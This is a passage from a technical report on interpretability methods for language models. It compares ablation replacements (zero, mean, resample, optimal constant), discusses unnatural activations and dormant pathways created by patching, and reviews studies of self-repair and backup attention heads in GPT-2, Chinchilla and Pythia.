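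Both results describe the network correctly. Deleting *N* breaks the model, but replacing it with the constant 5 barely changes the model's behavior. For a claim like "this neuron causes hallucination", the constant is irrelevant because it is present whether or not the model hallucinates, so mean ablation is the better test.

Even scaling *N* by 0.9 moves it to 4.32 or 4.68, both outside its natural range, and changes the logit more than mean ablation does. Resampling shifts the logit by 0.8, twice as much as mean ablation does. If the output depends linearly on the component, the squared change under resampling is on average exactly twice that under mean ablation, because the original value and its replacement both vary around the mean. A larger effect under resampling is therefore not evidence that the component is more important than mean ablation indicates.

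### A role that the mean hides

Mean ablation can also miss a component that matters on only a few inputs. Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on 2 prompts out of 100 and 0 on the rest, and each unit adds 0.4 to the logit of the word "unknown". Its mean is 0.2. On the two prompts where it is active, mean ablation lowers the logit by 9.8 × 0.4 = 3.92, which cuts the odds of "unknown" by a factor of about 50. On the other 98, it raises the logit by 0.08. The average change over all 100 prompts is

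(−2 × 3.92 + 98 × 0.08) / 100 = 0

If a component has a linear effect on the logit of one fixed token, the changes that mean ablation makes to that logit average to exactly zero over the dataset used to compute the mean. The cancellation is usually incomplete if later layers respond nonlinearly, or if the measure is the logit of the correct answer and that answer differs between prompts. In this example, zero ablation would show an average loss of 0.08, which is also easy to dismiss. The solution is to report the effect separately for prompts on which the component's output is far from its mean, or to use a measure in which opposite changes can't cancel, such as the average squared change.

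Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a related problem with sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. The task was to complete sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with the right name. When they ablated the 256 features that ranked as important on at least half the prompts, the model still got every answer right. When they instead ablated the features that ranked highest on each prompt, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The comparison isn't matched for size, since each prompt's set was the top 10% of many thousands of features, or over a thousand. Still, it shows that searching for features shared across prompts can miss the ones that determine the answer.

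### The constant that does the least harm

Let *p(x)* be the intact model's probabilities for the next token, and *p(x* | do(*C* = *a*)) its probabilities with the component fixed at *a*. Li and Janson define the optimal constant as

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x in D of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x | do(C = a)) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first and is zero if they are identical. The component's importance is the average divergence that remains at *a**.

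The argument for choosing the constant with the lowest average loss is that every constant deletes the same information about the prompt. If one constant does more damage than another, the lost information can't explain the difference. The best constant also does at least as well as any random replacement that is independent of the prompt, including resampling. The random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from using each value as a constant, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. This guarantee doesn't cover matched counterfactuals, because they depend on the prompt.

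There is no formula for *a**, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. If the rest of the network were linear and the loss were the squared distance between outputs, the mean would be optimal. Real networks are highly nonlinear, so the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice.

The comparison of methods covered all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The matched counterfactuals were the same sentences with the names replaced by other random names.

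| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Matched counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect (KL) | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with matched counterfactual | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

For the median component, a better constant would have avoided about 89% of the effect of zeroing and 67% of the effect of mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute all of this excess to spoofing. The rank correlation between zero ablation and matched counterfactuals was 0.590, so the two methods can produce considerably different lists of the most important components. Matched counterfactuals are a sensible benchmark but not ground truth. Their effect was close to the optimal constant's for the median component but more than eight times as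 large on average, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference.

The gap persists when researchers ablate most of the network at once. A circuit is a subset of components and connections supposed to carry out a task, and researchers usually test it by ablating everything else. Li and Janson searched for the best circuits with 1,000 connections. When they used optimal ablation on the rest of the network, the divergence was 32% lower than with matched counterfactuals, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling.

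Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task, although they think a model is unlikely to have many of these. Some spoofing can also remain, since a component that always sends a precise signal may have no neutral value. Because all later layers can respond to the constant, the search for *a** also favours values for which self-repair works well. A small effect under optimal ablation could therefore mean that the component is unimportant, or that it is important but has a good backup.

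Under the definition above, the optimal constant is the one that best preserves the model's original predictions, including its false ones. If a researcher studying hallucination instead tuned the constant to make answers more truthful, they would be steering the model, and success would be little evidence of what the component originally did.

### How conclusions have changed with the method

The first systematic comparisons were between ways of corrupting the input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared Gaussian noise with swapping the key token for a similar one, as in the Eiffel Tower example. Experiments with noise had led to the hypothesis that models recall facts in their early-to-middle MLP layers. When the researchers restored five MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was hardly visible with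 token swaps. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers were restored together. The researchers don't conclude that the noise result was an illusion, and token swaps gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

They found clearer evidence against noise in the sentences about two people. One head in the first layer of GPT-2 small helps with this task by attending from the second mention of a name to the first. Adding noise to the second mention removed most of this attention, and the head appeared harmful on two of the three outcome measures. This did not happen with token swaps. The researchers call the evidence tentative but recommend token swaps.

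Li and Janson later replaced the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise to them. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise-based results are hard to correct after the fact because noise blurred the result here but had sharpened the peak in the MLP layers relative to token swaps.

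Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on how the ablation is done. The published circuit for indirect object identification had a faithfulness of 87%, meaning that 87% of the logit difference between the right and wrong names remained after mean ablation of everything outside the circuit. Other reasonable procedures gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score, and ablating every token position lowered it. Replacing activations with values from prompts with other names gave lower scores than replacing them with the mean of those values. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean, which was about seven per sentence template in the original study.

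A second case shows spoofing especially clearly. Pythia 2.8B had to choose which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the entire model, accuracy fell to roughly 33%, the rate expected from guessing. When they instead used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%. They call this resampling, but in this report's terms it is a matched counterfactual, because the paired athlete always plays another sport. The drop to 0% shows only that the replacement contained a wrong answer, not that the ablated parts are more important than a drop to chance would suggest.

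They also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was known. The program calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection removes this information and breaks the program, while substituting the value from another input changes nothing. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but they used or approximated values from other inputs, while the circuit they were compared against was based on zeroing. When the same replacement was used for both, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

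Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement helps define the task. They recommend zero ablation for someone who wants the circuit to include whatever leads the model to predict a name as the next word, and mean ablation for someone interested only in how the model picks the right name.

These studies might suggest that no result based on zeros can be trusted, but a recent check was more reassuring. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks from five models with two to four billion parameters, using zero ablation for their main tests. They then repeated the tests with means from altered versions of the prompts. Their necessity score is the accuracy lost by ablating a circuit beyond the loss from a random set of equal size and type, divided by the intact accuracy. Their specificity gap is the number of percentage points by which a task suffers more from the loss of its own circuit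 than from the loss of other tasks' circuits. These are the averages for one of their two methods of finding circuits:

| | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits of heads and MLP blocks: necessity | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Circuits of heads and MLP blocks: specificity gap | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Circuits of neurons: necessity | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Circuits of neurons: specificity gap | 29.4 | 36.1 |

The main conclusion held up. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are necessary but not specific to a task, while circuits of neurons are much more specific. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under the two replacements correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.86 for neurons. Neuron circuits were just as necessary under mean ablation, so missing constants are unlikely to explain why ablating them lowers accuracy.

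Individual numbers were less stable. In Llama-3.2-3B, switching to mean ablation raised the specificity gap of the neuron circuits in the table from 19.9 to 32.2 points. For neuron circuits found with the other method, the switch lowered necessity from 0.48 to 0.39 in the same model and from 0.49 to 0.36 in its instruction-tuned version.

One likely reason for the overall agreement is that the random control sets received the same replacement as the circuits, so some of the general damage from zeros cancels out. The check also covers only two constants, zero and the mean, so an error common to both would not show up. Li and Subramani did not try resampling, matched counterfactuals or optimal constants.

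### Matching the replacement to the claim

The right replacement depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the claim allows more than one, repeating the test with a second replacement is a useful check that takes little extra work. If replacing the component's output with zeros has an effect but replacing it with its mean over a mixed dataset does not, this suggests that later layers rely on the constant part of that output, provided that the researcher has also checked for effects on rare prompts.

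| Claim | Suitable replacement | Main error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| The model still works if someone deletes the component | Zero | Mistaking a missing constant or an unfamiliar state for lost information about the prompt |
| The component's variation across these prompts affects the output | Mean over prompts with and without the behaviour | Missing a role that is rare, or one that is constant across the dataset |
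| The output depends on the component having the value that belongs to this prompt | Resample | Counting another prompt's information as damage |
| The component carries one particular piece of information | Matched counterfactual | Generalising from pairs that differ in more than that information |
| The model loses little without the component's information | Optimal constant | Overlooking a component whose loss later layers make up for |
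| The component can restore an answer after the input is corrupted | Clean value in a run with a swapped token, or with noise if no good swap exists | With noise, judging early components by how they handle meaningless input |
| The behaviour grows or shrinks with the component's activity | Scaling around the mean | Leaving the component's natural range |

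## Checking whether the altered activations are ones the model ever produces

Training shapes how a model's later layers respond to the internal states that ordinary text produces, but it doesn't constrain how they respond to other states. An off-distribution activation is an internal state that no natural input produces. If an intervention creates one, the output may change for reasons unrelated to the component's normal role. This happened when zeroing neuron *N*, which rests near 5, activated the dormant pathway *Q*.

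A more natural replacement value reduces the risk of creating activations the model never produces, but doesn't remove it, because later layers respond to the whole residual stream, not to one component at a time.

### Natural values in an unnatural combination

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give an example in which every number is natural and the combination is not. The internal state has four numbers, and the output is

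y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

On natural inputs, *h₁* always equals *h₂*, so they cancel and only *h₃* and *h₄* affect the result. The sign of *y* determines which of the two answers is given.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Input 1, with h₂ from input 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The patch only broke a cancellation. But because the patched output is exactly that of input 2, a researcher would probably conclude, mistakenly, that *h₂* carries the decision.

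Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, but combining values from different natural states can produce an unnatural one even without it. Suppose the natural values of two numbers fill a disc of radius *r* around zero. Taking the first number from the state (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc, at 1.41*r* from the centre. They prove that this can happen with every convex set of natural states (one without dents or holes) except a box with its sides parallel to the axes, where each number can take any of its values whatever the others are. The components of a language model are unlikely to vary so freely, because they all respond to the same prompt. So although resample ablation gives a component a value that the model naturally produces, the resulting overall state may be one it never produces.

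### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call an altered state divergent if no natural input of the intended class produces it. For example, when a patch is supposed to make the model treat a singular subject as plural, the altered state is divergent if no natural input with a plural subject produces it.

They looked for divergence in three common methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching along learned directions. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance the points in one set must be moved to match another set. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods, because the effect of a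 divergence depends on how later layers process it.

A divergence *v* is harmless to many claims if the rest of the computation, *ψ*, ignores it:

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every natural state x

Changing an activation to a value the model never produces can have no effect on a later layer. In the simplest case, the change adds a vector in the nullspace of the next weight matrix, which means the matrix multiplies it to zero. A later layer may also use only the sign of a number, so changing the number from 0.9 to 0.2 has no effect there, even if 0.2 never occurs together with the rest of the state. However, a change that leaves the final output the same may still alter an intermediate layer, which matters if the researcher's claim is about that layer.

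Pernicious divergence activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, another name for a dormant pathway. Their example has three units, and a positive sum means class A:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Class A has two natural states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with sums of 0.25 and 0.5. Class B also has two, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), both with a sum of 0. A researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B states, and both become class A, as intended. But (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which *u₁* and *u₂* are zero and *u₃* is 0.5. Its change of class comes entirely from the third unit, which is inactive on all four natural states.

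A patch can also cause a dormant behavioural change, which appears only in contexts that the researcher didn't test. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number for the context. The network still classifies the patched state as A when the context number is below 0.75, but classifies it as C above that. Without the patch, it switches to C only above 1.25. Because nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the nullspace and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

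They also test a remedy for methods that learn which direction to patch. It adds a penalty for moving the patched state *ĥ* away from *h\**, the average of natural states with the intended values:

penalty = ½ ‖ĥ − h\*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h\*)

In a language model with seven billion parameters, giving this penalty a small weight reduced the divergence without making the patches less successful. Another experiment, on an artificial task with ten classes, compared the usual training objective with a version of the penalty used on its own. The earth mover's distance was 0.032 with the usual objective and 0.007 with the penalty alone, and the success rate was above 99% with both. Across 30 training runs, directions with less divergence also transferred better to classes outside their training set, and divergence explained 73% of the variance in accuracy.

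The penalty doesn't distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues say that reducing the distance cannot rule out active hidden pathways. Using the penalty also requires knowing which natural states have the intended values, which is easier for ten artificial classes than for hallucination.

### How patching a direction can mislead

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a dormant pathway that arises when researchers patch a single direction. To patch along a direction *d* of length 1, a researcher changes how much of *d* the state contains and leaves everything else alone:

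h′ = h_target + (h_source · d − h_target · d) d

In a simple example, a component has two neurons. The first is +1 on prompts about Paris and −1 on prompts about Rome, but it has no effect on later computation. The second is 0 on all prompts, although each unit of its activation would add 2 to the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The component's activations are therefore (1, 0) for Paris and (−1, 0) for Rome. A researcher patches from a Paris prompt into a Rome prompt along the diagonal, *d* = (0.707, 0.707). The projections of the Paris and Rome activations onto *d* are 0.707 and −0.707, so the patch adds 1.414 × *d* = (1, 1) to the Rome activation.

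| Patched from the Paris prompt | New state | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second neuron | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | +2 |

The diagonal appears to represent the city, although the component does not affect the answer in normal use. The patch combines the first neuron, whose activation differs between the prompts but is disconnected from the output, with the second, which is connected to the output but dormant.

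Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They trained a direction to carry the order of the names. This direction was in an MLP between the heads that write this information and the heads that read it. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so its activations can change along at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space without affecting its output. They also trained a direction in the residual stream just after this MLP, and tested both directions on new names and sentence templates. The patch was meant to make the model prefer the wrong name, and a reduction above 100% in the table means it did so on average.

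| Patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues still found effective directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They therefore expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components, and recommend searching the residual stream instead.

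They acknowledge that the MLP might really contain two signals about name order that normally cancel each other out. They consider this less likely, partly because of the result with random weights, but concede that there is no agreed definition of the true mechanism.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary partly within the nullspace of the next layer, so a faithful direction may also have a disconnected part. A test that removes this part could therefore reject a correct explanation.

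Wu and colleagues' numerical example uses a toy network from Makelov and colleagues, with hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*) and output 2*h₂* + *h₃*. The third unit carries the signal, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the disconnected part of the unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this vector gives an output of only 1.8.

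But this vector has length 0.45, and the patching formula requires length 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it, and say that rescaling would increase the loss of effect. In fact, the output with rescaling is 5, so none of the effect is lost. The misleading direction in this network also keeps its full effect after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden state. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works, though the general point about nullspaces still holds.

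Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They repeated the search on the names task and got similar results: patching flipped 4% of answers in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They read the 4% as a failure to find anything, and warn that a large percentage reduction in logit difference can be trivial. For example, the logit difference falls by about 50% if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. The patch in this experiment removed much more, roughly 1.6 logits from an average difference of about 3.5. Makelov and colleagues argue that a contribution of this size matters because several components share the signal.

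In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only insert the other answer. This objection is stronger than the one to the first experiment.

The names experiment shows that a patch can shift the output as predicted, even on new sentences, when the component as a whole contributes almost nothing to that output. Wu and colleagues show that a direction having a disconnected part is not enough reason to dismiss it. Neither group could check its interpretation against a known mechanism.

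### Testing the checks on planted pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created cases where the correct conclusion was known by adding dormant pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before. After each intervention on the residual stream, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off. If the intervention had produced the predicted answer and switching off the pathways reversed it, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

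Liu and Chen first tested whether the distance from the altered state to the nearest natural one could identify these false successes. Their score, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen false success is further from the natural states than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", the score was between 0.21 and 0.46, so the false successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. They suggest that a dormant pathway can change the model's choice after a small alteration, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger one. On their other task, subject–verb agreement, the score never exceeded 0.62.

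A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of values each later MLP neuron took on natural prompts with the same answer. They then repeated the intervention with every neuron confined to its range, and measured how much of the margin between the two answers disappeared. This identified false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROC in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Moving the activations towards nearby natural combinations before the test raised it to at least 0.73 in most of these cases, but one stayed at chance.

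The residual stream offered only limited protection. When Liu and Chen trained directions on the pronoun task in models with planted out-of-range pathways, 81–100% of the successes depended mainly on those pathways. Penalizing unnatural downstream activity cut this share from nearly 100% to under 5% in GPT-2 small, the only model in which they tried it.

Planted pathways don't show how common natural ones are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal, where about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement showed such dependence. Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates, since later layers may compensate for the confinement itself. The low figures also aren't evidence against in-range pathways, because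 the same threshold caught at most 2.6% of the planted ones.

### Practical checks

The easiest check is to compare the activation's norm, or length, before and after the intervention. If the ratio of the two norms is far outside the natural range, that is a clear warning that the model may never produce the altered activation. A ratio within that range does little to rule this out, because the activation's direction may still be unnatural. In the Paris example, the state moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), but its length stays at 1.

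*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also measures the altered activation's cosine similarity to the unaltered one, and compares both measures with their variation across 3,000 natural trials in Gemma 3. Intervening at the next token position moved the activations about as far from normal but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a dormant pathway specific to the original position would produce the same pattern.

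Distance to the nearest natural activations takes direction into account. The researcher should measure it on the whole residual stream, since a component's value may look normal on its own but not in combination with the rest. The threshold has to come from natural activations held out of the reference set. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags any activation with a Mahalanobis distance above 2. This measure scales each direction by its natural spread, and the average squared distance on the reference data equals the number of dimensions. For a head with 64 outputs, a typical natural activation is therefore at a distance of about 8, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything. The library then labels a flagged activation pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. Removing a component that matters would also have a large effect, so this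 rule doesn't separate artifacts from real effects. Even a well-calibrated distance misses the false successes that Liu and Chen found close to natural states.

Loss on unrelated text can reveal general damage. The researcher applies the same ablation to ordinary documents and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. A large increase in loss suggests that general damage causes at least part of the effect on the target task, but the component may just have other uses. A small increase is evidence against general damage only in contexts like those documents, because the test would miss a dormant pathway that becomes active only on the target prompt.

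Agreement across replacement methods is more informative if the methods err in different ways. Replacing a component's activation with zero, its mean or its value on another prompt puts the model in different states, so the three methods are unlikely to activate the same dormant pathway. They can still share an error if the component's natural value is needed to keep some later neuron inactive, because all three remove that value. Disagreement shows that the result depends on the replacement, but it doesn't show which replacement is right.

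### Graded interventions and non-monotonic responses

A single full-strength intervention can't show where an effect begins. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a study of vision-language models, therefore blends the activations from two runs:

h(ε) = (1 − ε) h_target + ε h_source

It uses strengths *ε* of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An effect that appears only beyond the natural range is suspect. But the intermediate states aren't necessarily more natural than the endpoints. For example, a neuron whose activation is always near −1 or +1 never takes the halfway value of 0.

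A smooth response doesn't rule out a dormant pathway either. In the Paris example, a partial patch along the diagonal gives the state (−1 + *ε*, *ε*) and changes the logit difference by 2*ε*. The response is linear, but the dormant neuron causes all of it.

A non-monotonic response, in which the effect reverses as the intervention gets stronger, is a sign that the intervention may have activated something new. Suppose a neuron's activation *N* is naturally between 4 and 6, and the neuron adds *N* to the logit of a false answer. A later neuron adds 3 × max(0, 2 − *N*) to the same logit, so it contributes nothing at natural values of *N*. Lowering *N* from 5 to 2 reduces the logit by 3, as expected of a neuron that promotes the false answer. Lowering *N* to 0 activates the later neuron and leaves the logit 1 higher than at the start. A later section examines non-monotonic results for hallucination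 neurons.

The same shape can have other causes. If a direction represents the days of the week in order, moving from Monday to Wednesday passes through Tuesday, so the probability of "Tuesday" rises and then falls without the activations becoming unnatural. Self-repair can also bend the curve if it starts only after a certain amount of damage. With few prompts, the reversal may be noise.

To narrow down the cause, a researcher can first test whether the reversal recurs on new prompts, then compare where it occurs with the component's natural range. In the example with the false answer, the logit turns upward at 2, well below the natural minimum of 4. Confining later neurons to their natural ranges, as Liu and Chen do, would remove the reversal in this example. If the same thing happened in a real model, it would suggest a dormant pathway, but confining the neurons could also block self-repair.

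## Measuring how much later layers make up for a lost component

Suppose an early attention head adds 1.0 to the logit of the right answer, and a later head reads that signal and subtracts 0.7. Together they contribute 0.3. If a researcher ablates the early head, the later head has nothing left to oppose, so its −0.7 disappears as well and the logit falls by only 0.3. The early head's direct effect (DE) is 1.0, its total effect (TE) is 0.3, and the difference of 0.7 is self-repair:

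self-repair = DE − TE

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses the same definition, written as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes its direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The logit is a sum of contributions divided by a rescaling factor, so a researcher can also find out where the repair comes from:

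self-repair = sum of the changes in later components' contributions + effect of the final rescaling

Each contribution here uses the intact run's rescaling factor, as the direct effect does. In the three-component example from the first section, B's contribution changes by 1.5 and C's by 0.5.

Self-repair can exceed the direct effect, in which case the ablation raises the logit. It can also be negative for a component with a positive direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components do worse without the ablated one.

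### Erasure and backup

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that an ablation can have no total effect for two very different reasons. An input *u* sets an earlier component *x* to the same value, and a later component *f* depends on both. The output is

y = x + f(x, u)

With erasure, *f* = −*x*, so the later component always cancels the earlier one. With backup, *f* = 0 as long as *x* = *u*, and *f* = *u* otherwise, so the later component acts only if something has gone wrong with *x*. For *u* = 1, the values are:

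| | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Erasure, x ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup, x ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In both versions *x* has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0, so the formula gives a self-repair of 1. McGrath and colleagues call only the backup version self-repair, but Rushing and Nanda apply the term to both. A researcher has to look at *f* in the intact run to tell them apart. If *f* was already negative, the later component was erasing *x*'s contribution and the ablation stopped it. Rushing and Nanda call the resulting gain anti-erasure. If *f* was near zero and became positive after the ablation, the later component has taken over for *x*.

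The meaning of a small total effect depends on whether later layers were backing up *x* or erasing it. With backup, the intact model's answer did depend on *x*, but the ablation hides this. If the erasure is complete, *x* and the response to it cancel out in the intact model, so a total effect of zero is correct. In the opening example, 0.3 is also the early head's net contribution.

Erasure requires a causal link between the two components. If a third component makes one head add to a logit and another subtract from it, ablating the first head leaves the second unchanged, so there is no repair.

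### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Self-repair first attracted attention in work on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for this task. Three late attention heads, called name movers, attend to the correct name and copy it to the output, and they have the largest positive direct effects on the logit difference between the two names.

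Wang and colleagues then ablated all three heads at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They expected to find any copies of these heads that they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues measured the direct effects of the other heads again with the name movers ablated. Several heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. They selected eight with effects above 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. Four behaved much like the original name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the remaining two attended mainly to the repeated name.

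The circuit also contains two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. After the ablation, they lowered it less, and one began to support the right name. The first known case of self-repair therefore combined backup with a reduction in the opposing contribution.

A researcher who began by ablating these three heads and looked only at the total effect would probably have concluded that they were almost irrelevant. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout during GPT-2's training encouraged this redundancy, but did not establish the mechanism.

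### The hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in a larger model and on a different task. They used a 32-layer, seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts from the Counterfact dataset. A typical prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

For each prompt, the researchers first recorded how much every attention and MLP layer contributed to the logit of the model's top answer. They then ablated one layer at the last token position, replacing its output with its output on another prompt from the dataset, and recorded all the contributions again. They averaged over 15 replacements because individual ones gave very different results. They ablated whole attention or MLP layers, so the study doesn't show which heads were responsible.

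In examples from McGrath and colleagues, ablating an attention layer with a large direct effect made a later attention layer contribute much more. When they ablated layer 18, for instance, layer 20 took over part of its role, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They also found erasure, in which many late MLP layers lowered the logit of the top answer in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation.

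They then repeated the measurement for every layer and prompt, and compared each layer's direct effect with the summed response of all later layers. The response was strongest in the middle of the network, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. On average, it didn't fully restore the output at any layer past layer 13. The amount of compensation was also quite predictable. At layer 23, a linear fit on direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation between prompts. Other attention layers supplied much of the response to early ablations, but at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLPs reducing the logit less than they normally do.

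This model was trained without any dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues offer another possible explanation, which they didn't test. Training itself may occasionally break a component, and a model with spare components would then lose less performance.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, which is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurred when they ablated one head at a time on ordinary text. They studied GPT-2 Small and Medium, several Pythia models, Llama-7B and others, using text from The Pile, the collection on which the Pythia models were trained. They used a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for the rest. For each ablation, they replaced the head's output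 with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the actual next token.

A head usually has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so averages over all tokens would mostly reflect cases with nothing to repair. For most of their analyses, Rushing and Nanda kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was highest.

They found self-repair for many late-layer heads in every model family they tried. On average the repair was incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the logit noticeably. The amount of repair varied widely between heads, and they say a simple rule such as "later layers repair 70% of every late head" is plainly false.

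The variation between tokens was just as large. In Pythia-410M, two heads that showed clear repair on average showed almost none on some tokens, while on others the repair far exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model gave the right word a higher logit without the head than with it. Another head in the same model had substantial direct effects that were barely related to the change in the logit when it was removed. This contrasts with the 92% that McGrath and colleagues found at their most regular layer. The difference may be partly because Counterfact prompts all ask for the same kind of answer.

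Rushing and Nanda think incomplete repair is less of a problem for researchers who only want to know which components belong to a circuit. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they will usually still rank near the top even if their effects are underestimated by a large fraction. This doesn't apply to borderline components, or to narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete, such as the one where Wang and colleagues found only a 5% drop.

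### Repair without any component responding

In the Pythia models, a layer's attention heads and MLP read the same input, so a head in the last layer has no component after it. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for such heads. The only step between the head and the logits is the final LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream.

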